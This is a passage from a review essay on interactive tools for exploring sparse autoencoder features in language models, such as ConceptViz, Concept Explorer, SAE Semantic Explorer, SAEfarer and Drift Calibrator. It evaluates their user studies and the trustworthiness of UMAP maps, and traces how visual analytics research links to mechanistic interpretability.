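Twelve undergraduate and master's students in computer science each received $20 to try ConceptViz. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs, but only three had experience in explainability research. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes finding the one feature most relevant to an assigned topic, "negative emotions". They then had 20 minutes to find and check at least one feature on a topic of their choice, and another 20 for a questionnaire and an interview.

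The six views averaged between 4.42 and 4.58 on a five-point scale. Ease of learning scored lowest, at 4.33, while the workflow and willingness to use the system again both scored 4.67. Of the 120 answers, 116 were "agree" or "strongly agree" and the other four were neutral.

The interviews contain more criticism than the ratings. One student found that relevant and irrelevant features were sometimes mixed on the map, and that steering could take several attempts to show anything useful. Another wanted smoother colour changes between clusters. A third asked for more automatic suggestions of explanations and sentences, and a fourth wanted a diagram of the transformer showing what the parts of the interface refer to. One of the students also pointed out that choosing an SAE well requires knowing what early and late layers tend to represent.

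Li and colleagues do not report which features the students chose for "negative emotions", whether their choices agreed, or how well the chosen features worked. The researchers could have scored each chosen feature by testing it on sentences that other people had labelled as negative or not, and counting how often its activation matched the label. They could also have tested the claim that existing dashboards lack a workflow by giving half of the students Neuronpedia instead. The study shows that students with some background liked ConceptViz and could follow it after a short introduction, but it can't show whether they understood features better than they would have with an ordinary dashboard.

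### Three more maps

In October 2025, Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) published a simpler map for readers who may never have heard of an SAE. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) uses interactive figures to explain how an SAE works. In one, the reader strengthens a cat feature and sees the model's answer change. The article then uses UMAP to plot 16,384 features from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, in clusters named by a language model. Readers can hover over a point to see its label or search for a topic. Many of the features concern programming, which Hussein and colleagues think probably reflects the training data. The article ends with a Neuronpedia demo for steering the model and does not evaluate the map.

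A single map of so many features is cluttered. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, address this with Concept Explorer, which shows a small selection of features first and adds the rest as the user zooms in. Their method, called HUMAP, makes the selection in four steps:

1. It links each feature to its neighbours, with stronger links between features whose explanations are more alike.
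2. It simulates random walks along the links. The chance of moving from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is $T_{ij} = p_{ij}/\sum_m p_{im}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the strength of their link. A feature with links of 0.6 and 0.2 sends the walk along the first 75% of the time.
3. It keeps the features that the walks visit most, called landmarks, and repeats the process on them to get a coarser level.
4. It draws each level with UMAP. Selecting a landmark opens the features in its "region of influence" on the level below.

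Marcílio-Jr and Eler designed the tool around three questions: what the main concepts are, which are rarest, and how concepts overlap. They demonstrated it on 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, and used GPT-5 mini to explain each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most. In the punctuation region, they found a feature for dashes and list markers. In another region, expanding one landmark revealed 20 features, including groups for programming tokens and list separators.

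The design suits the first question better than the second. Random walks mostly visit features with many close neighbours, so unusual features rarely become landmarks and tend to be missing from the overview. Concept Explorer tries to compensate by highlighting isolated points and small regions. But a feature is isolated here because its explanation is unusual, regardless of how often it is active. Dashes are common in ordinary text, yet the dash feature is one of the paper's examples of a rare concept. A feature's density, meaning how often it is active, would measure rarity more directly.

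In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) question whether anyone should try to map all features at once, since many are of poor quality. Their SAE Semantic Explorer begins with lists of concepts that people already understand. THINGSplus has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and a second list has 1,683 topics from eight academic disciplines. For each concept, the tool queries Neuronpedia for features with similar explanations. It works with all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, with about 65,000 features in each.

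The tool displays the selected features with UMAP and, alongside it, with ball mapper, a method that doesn't flatten them. Ball mapper draws a ball of fixed radius around one feature in the original space, then around another that no ball yet covers, until every feature is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node in a graph, and two nodes are connected if their balls share a feature. For example, if four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 5 and the radius is 1.2, a ball at 0 contains the points 0 and 1, a ball at 2 contains 1 and 2, and a ball at 5 contains only itself. The graph has three nodes, and only the first two are connected, because they share the point at 1.

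Yan and colleagues used this graph to see which concepts lie on the border between two categories. One node, between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees. A path through neighbouring nodes led from mathematics to computer science. They also found that features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in the first layer but mostly separate in the last. These examples come from the tool's makers, who report no user study.

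### Can distances on a map be trusted?

Two points that are close together on these maps don't always have the same thing in common:

| Map | What decides a feature's position | How the tool draws it |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptViz | The meaning of its explanation | UMAP, with clusters of three sizes |
| PAIR | Not stated | UMAP |
| Concept Explorer | The meaning of its explanation | UMAP at several levels |
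| SAE Semantic Explorer | Its direction in the model's activations | UMAP, and a graph of overlapping groups |

If two features have nearly the same direction but different explanations, ConceptViz will place them far apart, while SAE Semantic Explorer should place them together. A reader of PAIR's map can't tell which kind of similarity it shows.

Flattening causes errors in any of them, partly for geometrical reasons. Four unrelated features, with vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, are all $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. No four points on a flat page can all be the same distance from each other. If the features are placed at the corners of a square, the pairs along the sides can keep the right distance, but the two diagonal pairs are 41% too far apart, so they look less related than the others even though they aren't. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2b has room for 2,304 directions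 at right angles, so a flat map of its features has to show many differences that don't exist.

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 of them in ConceptViz, and arranges the points so that linked ones tend to stay close. It doesn't try to preserve every distance, so the closeness of two points is a more reliable guide to similarity than the gap between two clusters, but UMAP doesn't guarantee that either is accurate. The makers of these tools disagree about how serious this is. Li and colleagues write that UMAP preserves both local relationships and the overall structure, whereas Yan and colleagues warn of "severe structural distortions".

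Yan and colleagues support the warning with an example of three features for music albums. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP misrepresents how close they are, while ball mapper puts all three in one node. Yan and colleagues also compare the two displays on the middle layers, where UMAP shows two large clusters and ball mapper shows several smaller ones. This comparison is less convincing because, by default, the program shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features, which may itself break large groups into small ones.

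The student who complained that ConceptViz mixed relevant and irrelevant features had probably noticed the same problem. ConceptViz uses the same vectors to match features to the query and to place them on the map. The matching features are by definition the ones closest to the query in the full 3,072 dimensions, so if they are scattered among the others on the map, flattening the vectors has lost at least some of that information.

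A map of explanations also reproduces any mistakes in them. In the appendix to the Concept Explorer paper, several explanations mention double angle brackets; one describes tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". But the prompt that asked GPT-5 mini for these explanations put such brackets around every token on which the feature was active, and the model almost certainly treated the highlighting as part of the text. Even a perfectly accurate layout would have grouped these features by an error in their labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list placeholder markers like these brackets among the concepts they found.

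SAE Semantic Explorer avoids some of this by placing features according to their directions. But it still selects features by their explanations, so, like Neuronpedia's own search, it can miss badly labelled ones. A search for "fox" retrieved features about Fox News in successive layers.

The maps are therefore reasonable places to look for candidates but poor evidence that two features are related. To check that, users need a list of a feature's nearest neighbours in the original space. SAE Semantic Explorer helps by highlighting the three nearest features when the user clicks on a point. A score for the whole map would also help. It could be based on how many of each feature's ten nearest neighbours in the original space are still among its ten nearest on the map. None of the four projects reports such a score, though it would partly answer an expert who tried AttentionViz and asked how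 to know whether to trust such plots.

### SAEfarer: finding features behind a classifier's mistakes

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for models that sort texts into categories. Because such a model can be right or wrong, users can choose features by finding those that tend to be active when it is wrong, without needing a map or a query.

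The main example is a version of BERT that labels news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Kerrigan and colleagues trained an SAE with 6,144 features on one of its layers, allowing only eight to be active on each token. For every feature, SAEfarer collects the articles that activate it and counts the combinations of predicted and true category. The user picks a combination, and the tool ranks the features by its share:

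| Predicted category | True category | Share of the feature's articles that the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| World | World | correctly labels World |
| Business | Sci/Tech | labels Business when they are Sci/Tech |
| Business | Different | wrongly labels Business |
| Any | Different | gets wrong in any way |

If a feature is active in 40 articles and the classifier labels 10 of them Business when they are Sci/Tech, the feature scores 25% on the second row. A feature that is active in only two articles scores 100% and ranks far higher if the classifier makes this mistake on both. SAEfarer shows each feature's activation frequency beside the ranking, so a careful user can spot such cases.

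The tool runs in a Jupyter notebook. One tab summarises the model and the SAE, another lists the ranked features, and a third shows a single feature. The third tab has top examples and a box for testing new text, like an ordinary dashboard. It also shows the classifier's results on the articles that activate the feature, and plots the probability of each category at different levels of activation. Using these displays, Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature for sports statistics that is associated with correct Sports labels, and another that is associated with Sci/Tech articles the classifier mistakes for Business.

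The rankings show only that a feature and a mistake occur together, a limit Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. A feature for video game consoles might have a high error rate because articles about consoles are often partly about business, even if the classifier doesn't use the feature. SAEfarer has no counterpart to ConceptViz's steering view, so the user can't switch the feature off and see whether the label changes. The rankings also treat weak and strong activations alike, although weak ones are often less specific. For example, one feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons but also activates weakly on text about international conflict in general.

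Five PhD students who study interpretability or explainability tried the tool in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and practice questions, they used it to explore the news classifier for 30 minutes. They then rated the tool on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. The scores ranged from 70 to 90 and averaged 79, which counts as "good". The students found the rankings helpful, but some had trouble working out how to sort by error rate.

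SAEfarer shows only a few words around each active token, and several students asked for the whole article so they could tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. Pasting a snippet into the test box could also change the activations, because they depend on words outside the snippet. Some snippets are ambiguous without more context. In one example from the paper, a feature for the Space Shuttle is weakly active on "like something from the uss enterprise", which Kerrigan and colleagues take to be about the aircraft carrier. The article is labelled Sci/Tech, so it could just as well be about the ship in *Star Trek*.

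Most of the students also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, which Anthropic's second interface had offered in 2023 and sae_vis a year later. One student, who had found some features impossible to interpret, thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

The practice questions had right answers, but Kerrigan and colleagues used them to check that the students could operate the tool and don't report the results. In the main session, nobody knew beforehand what the students should find. The researchers could have introduced a known flaw by training a classifier on data in which, for example, all articles mentioning a certain company were mislabeled. If more students found the flaw with SAEfarer than with an ordinary list of mistakes, that would be good evidence for the tool, even with a modest number of participants.

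### Drift Calibrator and a study that measured accuracy

On 15 October 2026, Neuronpedia announced Drift Calibrator, a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, under the heading "UI Research". Researchers at the lab had already tested an interface that shows how a chatbot's behaviour drifts during a conversation. Drift Calibrator probably grew out of that work, but the released version may differ from the one they tested.

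Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn designed the interface in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) for ordinary chatbot users, for whom they consider ConceptViz, SAE Semantic Explorer and Concept Explorer too specialised. In their earlier study, *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for their own chatbots and misjudged 11 of 15 traits.

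The newer interface tracks six traits of Llama 3.1 8B: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. It uses no SAE. For each trait, Karny and colleagues had the model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be empathetic and to be unempathetic. They averaged the activations in each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction $v$. The score for the current state of the conversation is then

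$$s = \frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where $a$ is the activation vector at the last token of the user's message, just before the model replies. If $v = (2, 0)$ and $a = (1, 3)$, the dot product is 2 and the score is $2/4 = 0.5$. The interface rescales the scores to make the traits comparable.

A circular chart shows all six traits at the current turn, and a panel below it shows how one of them has changed since the start. Clicking a trait shows its history, and clicking an earlier turn restores that turn's chart and scrolls the chat to the matching message. After each message, the interface indicates which trait changed most.

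Karny and colleagues tested this on 246 people recruited online, a far larger group than in the studies of SAE browsers. Everyone first chatted for ten minutes without any display. In a second session, one group again had no display, another had a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and the third had the full interface. Participants rated the six traits before and after each chat. The researchers compared these ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the scores computed inside the model, and defined the error as the root mean square difference over the six traits. Someone who is off by 0.6 on every trait has an error of 0.6.

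Without a display, the average error was between 0.6 and 0.7, and it rose after people had talked to the chatbot. In the second session, the groups with a display made smaller errors than the group without one, by about a third of a standard deviation on the main measure (d = −0.36, p = .008). The full interface also did better than the fixed chart (d = −0.32, p = .037), but only when the researchers compared ratings with the average score over the whole conversation. The benefit appeared mainly in conversations with a chatbot told to play any role the user proposed.

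However, the study's correct answers are the same scores that the display shows. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy them, because they had to combine many turns into one judgement. That is true, but estimating the average of numbers on a screen still partly tests how well people read the screen, so the result doesn't establish that they understood the chatbot's behaviour better.

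One participant, P224, asked the chatbot for advice about making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator, and judged the replies by reading them. They seemed "very kind and empathetic", so P224 gave the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal score averaged −0.38, and Karny and colleagues count the rating as a large error, though they note that the replies read as supportive on the surface. If the replies were kind, P224 may have described the chatbot's behaviour correctly, and the score may have been measuring something else.

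Before the study, the researchers checked the scores by having Claude write instructions calling for different levels of each trait. The scores followed the requested levels closely ($R^2$ of at least 0.90 for every trait). The scores responded less in simulated conversations. A message meant to make the ordinary assistant more empathetic raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while one meant to make it more sycophantic raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. It would be fairer to judge the participants against ratings of the same conversations by people who had never seen the display. Participants could instead predict how the chatbot would answer a new message, and the researchers could compare those predictions with its answer.

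Participants without a display also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while those with one showed no significant increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that the display tempers overconfidence, but the increase without it was barely significant (p = .046), and a significant change in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

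Despite these weaknesses, the study has a comparison group and measures users' accuracy separately from their satisfaction, which the tests of ConceptViz and SAEfarer do not. Users considered the fixed chart clearer than the full interface, but their judgements with it were less accurate on the main measure. Clarity ratings alone would therefore have favoured the design that did worse on that measure.

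### Use by interpretability researchers

Neuronpedia's release of Drift Calibrator is the clearest case of an interpretability group taking up one of these projects. If the tool follows the study's interface, however, it will mainly help chatbot users rather than researchers looking for features. PAIR's article, which Neel Nanda co-wrote, was a joint product from the start, but it explains SAEs to newcomers and isn't a research tool.

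There is weaker evidence that interpretability researchers use the other four tools, ConceptViz, SAE Semantic Explorer, Concept Explorer and SAEfarer. Their papers describe demonstrations and study sessions but don't report researchers using the tools in their own projects, so it is unclear how many have tried them since. Yan and colleagues presented SAE Semantic Explorer at a mechanistic interpretability workshop, so researchers in the field have at least had a chance to see it.

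Uptake of these tools could be slow for practical reasons. Anyone who wants to use ConceptViz on a new model needs explanations for all its features and has to recompute the map, which Li and colleagues say is the step that takes the most computation for larger SAEs. Neuronpedia already has the explanations and gives every feature a permanent address. A researcher who finds a feature in SAE Semantic Explorer can follow a link to its Neuronpedia page and may well do the rest of the work there. SAEfarer is more likely to gain regular users because it runs in a notebook beside the user's code and relates features to a classifier's mistakes, which the public feature libraries don't do.

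## People, code and citations linking the two traditions

Drift Calibrator appeared on Neuronpedia in October 2026, long after the main interpretability interfaces were developed. Evidence that visual analytics influenced those interfaces has to come from earlier years, through people who worked in both fields, code the tools reuse, and work cited in the tools' papers.

### Who worked in both fields

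Adam Pearce is the clearest link between the two traditions. His co-authors on the 2021 paper *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* included Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, visualization researchers who helped found Google's PAIR group. By March 2025 he was at Anthropic, where he was one of eight core contributors to *Circuit Tracing*, which has 27 authors. *Circuit Tracing* lists its interface among eight key decisions about the method, alongside the choice of transcoders and the pruning of graphs. Pearce also co-wrote the paper that applied the graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the one that added attention to them.

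Pearce can't be credited with particular parts of the graph explorer, because an author list doesn't show who designed which pane. The basic design of Anthropic's feature dashboard can't be credited to him either. Brian Chen built the dashboard with support from Shan Carter, and Pearce is not an author of the 2023 paper that introduced it.

Carter connects the dashboard to *Distill*, where he had published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with Chris Olah and several others, including the visualization researcher Arvind Satyanarayan. At least one member of the older field therefore helped write the best-known article in the other tradition behind the newer tools.

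Wattenberg's contact with Anthropic predates most of the tools. In 2022 he and Olah both co-authored *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studies how a network can store more features than it has neurons. He and Viégas then co-authored AttentionViz at Harvard. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues thanked him and 34 others for comments on a draft of *Circuit Tracing*. That year he also co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Neel Nanda and several Anthropic researchers. Anthropic's team thus had easy access to an expert on interactive graphics, but these links are weak evidence that he influenced its interfaces. *Toy Models* is about a different subject, and comments on a finished draft usually come too late to change an interface's design.

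PAIR's article with the map of SAE features is the most explicit collaboration between the two traditions. Its eight authors include Nanda and Emily Reif, another author of the 2021 BERT paper. Hussein and colleagues thank Viégas, Wattenberg and James Wexler, one of the creators of LIT. The article appeared in October 2025, two years after Anthropic's feature browser and seven months after its graph explorer, so it can't have influenced the original design of either.

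People within interpretability are much more closely connected. Chen, Carter and Trenton Bricken, who worked on successive versions of Anthropic's dashboard, all co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, as did Callum McDougall, who rebuilt the dashboard as sae_vis. Rodrigo Luger, the first author of HeadVis, and Dan Mossing, who helped make Transformer Debugger, commented on a draft of the paper. A designer in this group could pick up a colleague's layout by working with them, while ideas from visual analytics had to come through a few people or through reading.

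### Whose code the tools reuse

Shared code is better evidence of a link than a shared author because it carries a working design from one tool to the next. CircuitsVis descends from PySvelte in this way, and sae_vis reproduces the panels of Anthropic's browser. Anthropic released its graph explorer under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it, and Hanna and colleagues built it into circuit-tracer. By default, circuit-tracer represents the model with an extended version of the model object from Nanda's library, TransformerLens, so users can run the same interventions on it. Researchers who add their own transcoders supply the top-activating examples in Neuronpedia's file format.

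All of this borrowing is between tools in the newer tradition. None of the post-2022 tools described so far is known to contain code from LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, BertViz, exBERT, LIT or Dodrio. The two oldest, LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis, would have been hard to reuse for transformers because their displays follow the structure of recurrent networks. BertViz would have been easier to reuse because it already drew a transformer's attention in a notebook.

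One exception is D3, a graphics library that visualization researchers at Stanford published in 2011. It underlies Plotly, which Nanda used for his heatmaps. D3 helps programmers tie shapes on the screen to data and update them when the data change. It doesn't determine which data a researcher needs to see, so its use is weak evidence that anyone adopted the advice in the LSTMVis or Dodrio papers.

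Since 2022, material has mostly moved in the other direction, with ConceptViz, SAE Semantic Explorer and PAIR's article all drawing on Neuronpedia.

Reuse also gives a few early designers a lot of influence. Everyone who makes a graph on Neuronpedia uses panes based on the ones arranged by Anthropic's team, which included Pearce. If he brought an idea from Google, thousands of users may have encountered it without any later paper mentioning its origin.

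### What the papers cite

The circuit-tracer paper lists 43 references, none of them to a visual analytics system. It doesn't cite LSTMVis, BertViz, exBERT or LIT, even though it has a section on earlier interpretability libraries. Some of the references are to visual tools or work on them, such as sae_vis, Neuronpedia and a 2017 *Distill* article on feature visualization, but these come from machine learning.

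Visualization researchers do appear in the list as authors. Wattenberg co-wrote three of the 43 works, one of them with Viégas:

| Work | Why Hanna and colleagues cite it |
|---|---|
| *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) | Single neurons respond to many concepts |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | Models probably have to represent more concepts than they have neurons |
| *Archetypal SAE* (2025) | It proposes a new kind of sparse dictionary that users could test in circuit-tracer |

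All three citations concern features, not how to display them. The first is to the BERT paper, whose main warning was that a neuron's top-activating examples can suggest a clear but wrong interpretation. Hanna and colleagues cite it for polysemanticity, and soon afterwards write that the examples with the highest activations are typically the most informative. They also describe sampling from the whole range of activations, so they haven't ignored the problem. Still, citing visualization researchers does not show that a paper adopted their advice about displays.

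The absence of older tools is also less striking because the list leaves out most earlier research of any kind, with 36 of its 43 works dating from 2023 or later. It does cite a 1997 neuroscience paper for the mathematics of sparse features, which shows that its authors were willing to credit another field. For the layout of the panes, they credit *Circuit Tracing*, a much closer source.

Any influence from visual analytics would therefore be more likely to appear in *Circuit Tracing* itself. Its related-work section has headings for methods of finding features, methods of finding circuits, and earlier studies of particular behaviours, but none for visual tools. Ameisen and colleagues do mention a "more powerful visualization suite" as one difference between their work and two earlier papers on transcoders. They also say that finding interfaces that "manage the cognitive load" of understanding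 complex computations is a fundamental challenge of interpretability. That concern would fit in a visual analytics paper, but the wording alone doesn't show where it came from.

HeadVis is the clearest exception. In their related-work section, Luger and colleagues describe four earlier interactive tools and write that HeadVis "is inspired by these works". The descriptions fit tools that were already well known:

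| How Luger and colleagues describe the tool | Tool that fits |
|---|---|
| It examines BERT's heads on one prompt and explains attention patterns at the level of neurons | BertViz, whose third view shows the entries of query and key vectors |
| It adds a search that matches the user's input against an annotated collection | exBERT, with its annotated *Wizard of Oz* |
| It places queries and keys from many examples in one shared space | AttentionViz |
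| It starts from a prompt and a behaviour, and finds the heads, neurons and SAE features that contribute | Transformer Debugger |

At least two of the four tools, exBERT and AttentionViz, had visualization researchers among their authors, so the acknowledgement is good evidence that Anthropic's interpretability researchers knew this work by 2026. It is weaker evidence about how they designed HeadVis, because a related-work section doesn't show when they first saw each tool or what they took from it. Luger and colleagues make only one specific comparison, between AttentionViz's shared space and their own PCA plots. They introduce HeadVis as a counterpart to Anthropic's feature dashboards, which suggests that it was modelled mainly on them.

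Acknowledgement of earlier visual tools also doesn't follow the movement of people. The HeadVis paper discusses these tools more fully than *Circuit Tracing* does, though Pearce and Carter are authors of *Circuit Tracing* and not of the HeadVis paper. Counting shared authors and counting citations can therefore give different answers about how closely the same research group is linked to earlier work.

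A missing citation is particularly weak evidence. Suppose that a team that has learned from an older tool cites it 30% of the time, and that a team that hasn't learned from it cites it anyway 2% of the time. If both cases are equally likely to begin with, the probability that a team learned from the tool is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.02} \approx 94\% \text{ if it cites the tool}, \qquad \frac{0.70}{0.70+0.98} \approx 42\% \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

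A citation would make influence nearly certain, while the lack of one only lowers the estimate from 50% to 42%. The figures are invented, but this imbalance is realistic whenever people often leave out their influences. When a paper is cited for something other than its design, as in the BERT example, the citation is weaker evidence of influence than this calculation suggests.

A designer can also pick up a technique without reading about it. Linked highlighting and details that appear on hover are common in news graphics, maps and business software. Someone who has used them for years may add them to a new tool without thinking of them as research results. In that case, the designer has neither taken them directly from LSTMVis nor invented them independently.

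Dated design notes showing what the designers had looked at and which layouts they tried first would be better evidence of influence than another count of references. Strobelt and colleagues gave a similar account of their abandoned LSTMVis prototypes. Ameisen and colleagues' notes on their interface mostly cover how the public version differs from the internal one.

### The charge of repeating earlier work

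Since at least 2023, critics have accused mechanistic interpretability of ignoring earlier research. That year, Stephen Casper of MIT argued in a series of online posts that safety researchers were renaming and reinventing ideas already studied in other fields. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) make this criticism in detail, comparing the newer community with natural language processing (NLP) researchers who had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. They write that current research is often "reinventing their methods and rediscovering their findings".

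Their history explains how this could happen without anyone meaning to ignore earlier work. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image classifiers, to distinguish his study of neurons and their connections from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Saliency maps were the usual way to explain such networks, but many researchers had begun to distrust them. Olah's programme was new in image research, but NLP researchers were already examining attention patterns and individual neurons in language models. When his group turned to language in 2021, it entered a field that had its own methods, workshops and disputes.

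Saphra and Wiegreffe identify parallels in several areas:

- **Attention.** By 2019, researchers had found heads in BERT that follow grammar, and others had questioned whether attention weights explain a model's output. Later work again assigns jobs to heads from their attention patterns.
- **Neurons.** Early studies linked single neurons to sentiment, grammar or bias, and then ran into neurons with several meanings. SAEs are a newer response to the same difficulty.
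- **Probes.** A probe is a small model trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal vectors. Without careful controls, some probes seemed to find more information in random vectors than in trained ones. SAEs now face similar doubts about whether their features reflect what the model uses.

The last parallel matters for feature dashboards. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights, the kind of control that the dispute over probes had shown to be necessary. Whether interpretable features reflect what a model has learned remains an open question, and a 2025 paper in circuit-tracer's reference list argues that SAEs can produce such features even for untrained transformers.

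Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that some of the newer work is original. They credit the work on induction heads with going beyond earlier studies of single heads, because it explained how pairs of heads work together. They also say that mechanistic researchers use interventions to test their claims about attention more often than their predecessors did. Studying a familiar component can still lead to new results, especially if the tests are stricter.

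According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers reply that their detailed explanations provide deeper insight into how models behave. That defends the value of their work but doesn't answer the complaint about credit, because a study can go deeper than an earlier one and still fail to mention it. The paper also describes the neglect as mutual, since most NLP interpretability researchers were unaware of the mechanistic work on images while their own field was growing.

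Some of the newer papers acknowledge their predecessors. Ameisen and colleagues mention a "long line of 'Bertology' research", meaning studies of BERT, that used attention patterns and probes. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Nanda, Wattenberg and researchers from Anthropic. He now works on the field's problems with the people he criticised, though he hasn't necessarily withdrawn his criticism.

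The dispute is almost entirely about methods and findings. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers by background and network into two communities, one centred on NLP conferences and the other on AI safety. Visualization researchers such as Wattenberg don't fit neatly into either. So even if Saphra and Wiegreffe are right about every method that CircuitsVis and Neuronpedia display, their argument can't show that the builders of those tools repeated earlier interface designs.

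They note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who starts there will probably miss most of the older visual tools as well as the older methods, since LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, BertViz, exBERT and LIT had all appeared by 2020.

Methods and displays overlap most in plots of attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that some of the known problems with attention weights have longstanding solutions. One of the papers they cite, by Goro Kobayashi and colleagues in 2020, proposed measuring a token's contribution by

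$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head would copy from token $j$. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 but would copy a vector of length 0.1 from it, and gives a noun a weight of 0.2 but would copy a vector of length 2. The contributions are 0.08 and 0.4, so the noun matters more even though a plot of the weights would make the first token look four times as important.

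The value-weighted attention in McDougall's modified version of CircuitsVis uses nearly the same idea. He may have known the 2020 paper, heard the idea from a colleague, or noticed the problem in his own plots and fixed it. The published code and its later use in AMICI are consistent with all three.

The split between the NLP and mechanistic communities has narrowed. Hanna and colleagues presented circuit-tracer at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, which NLP interpretability researchers founded in 2018, years before most mechanistic work on language models. Yonatan Belinkov commented on the draft of *Circuit Tracing*. Saphra and Wiegreffe repeatedly cite his work on probes and neurons in their history of the older NLP community.
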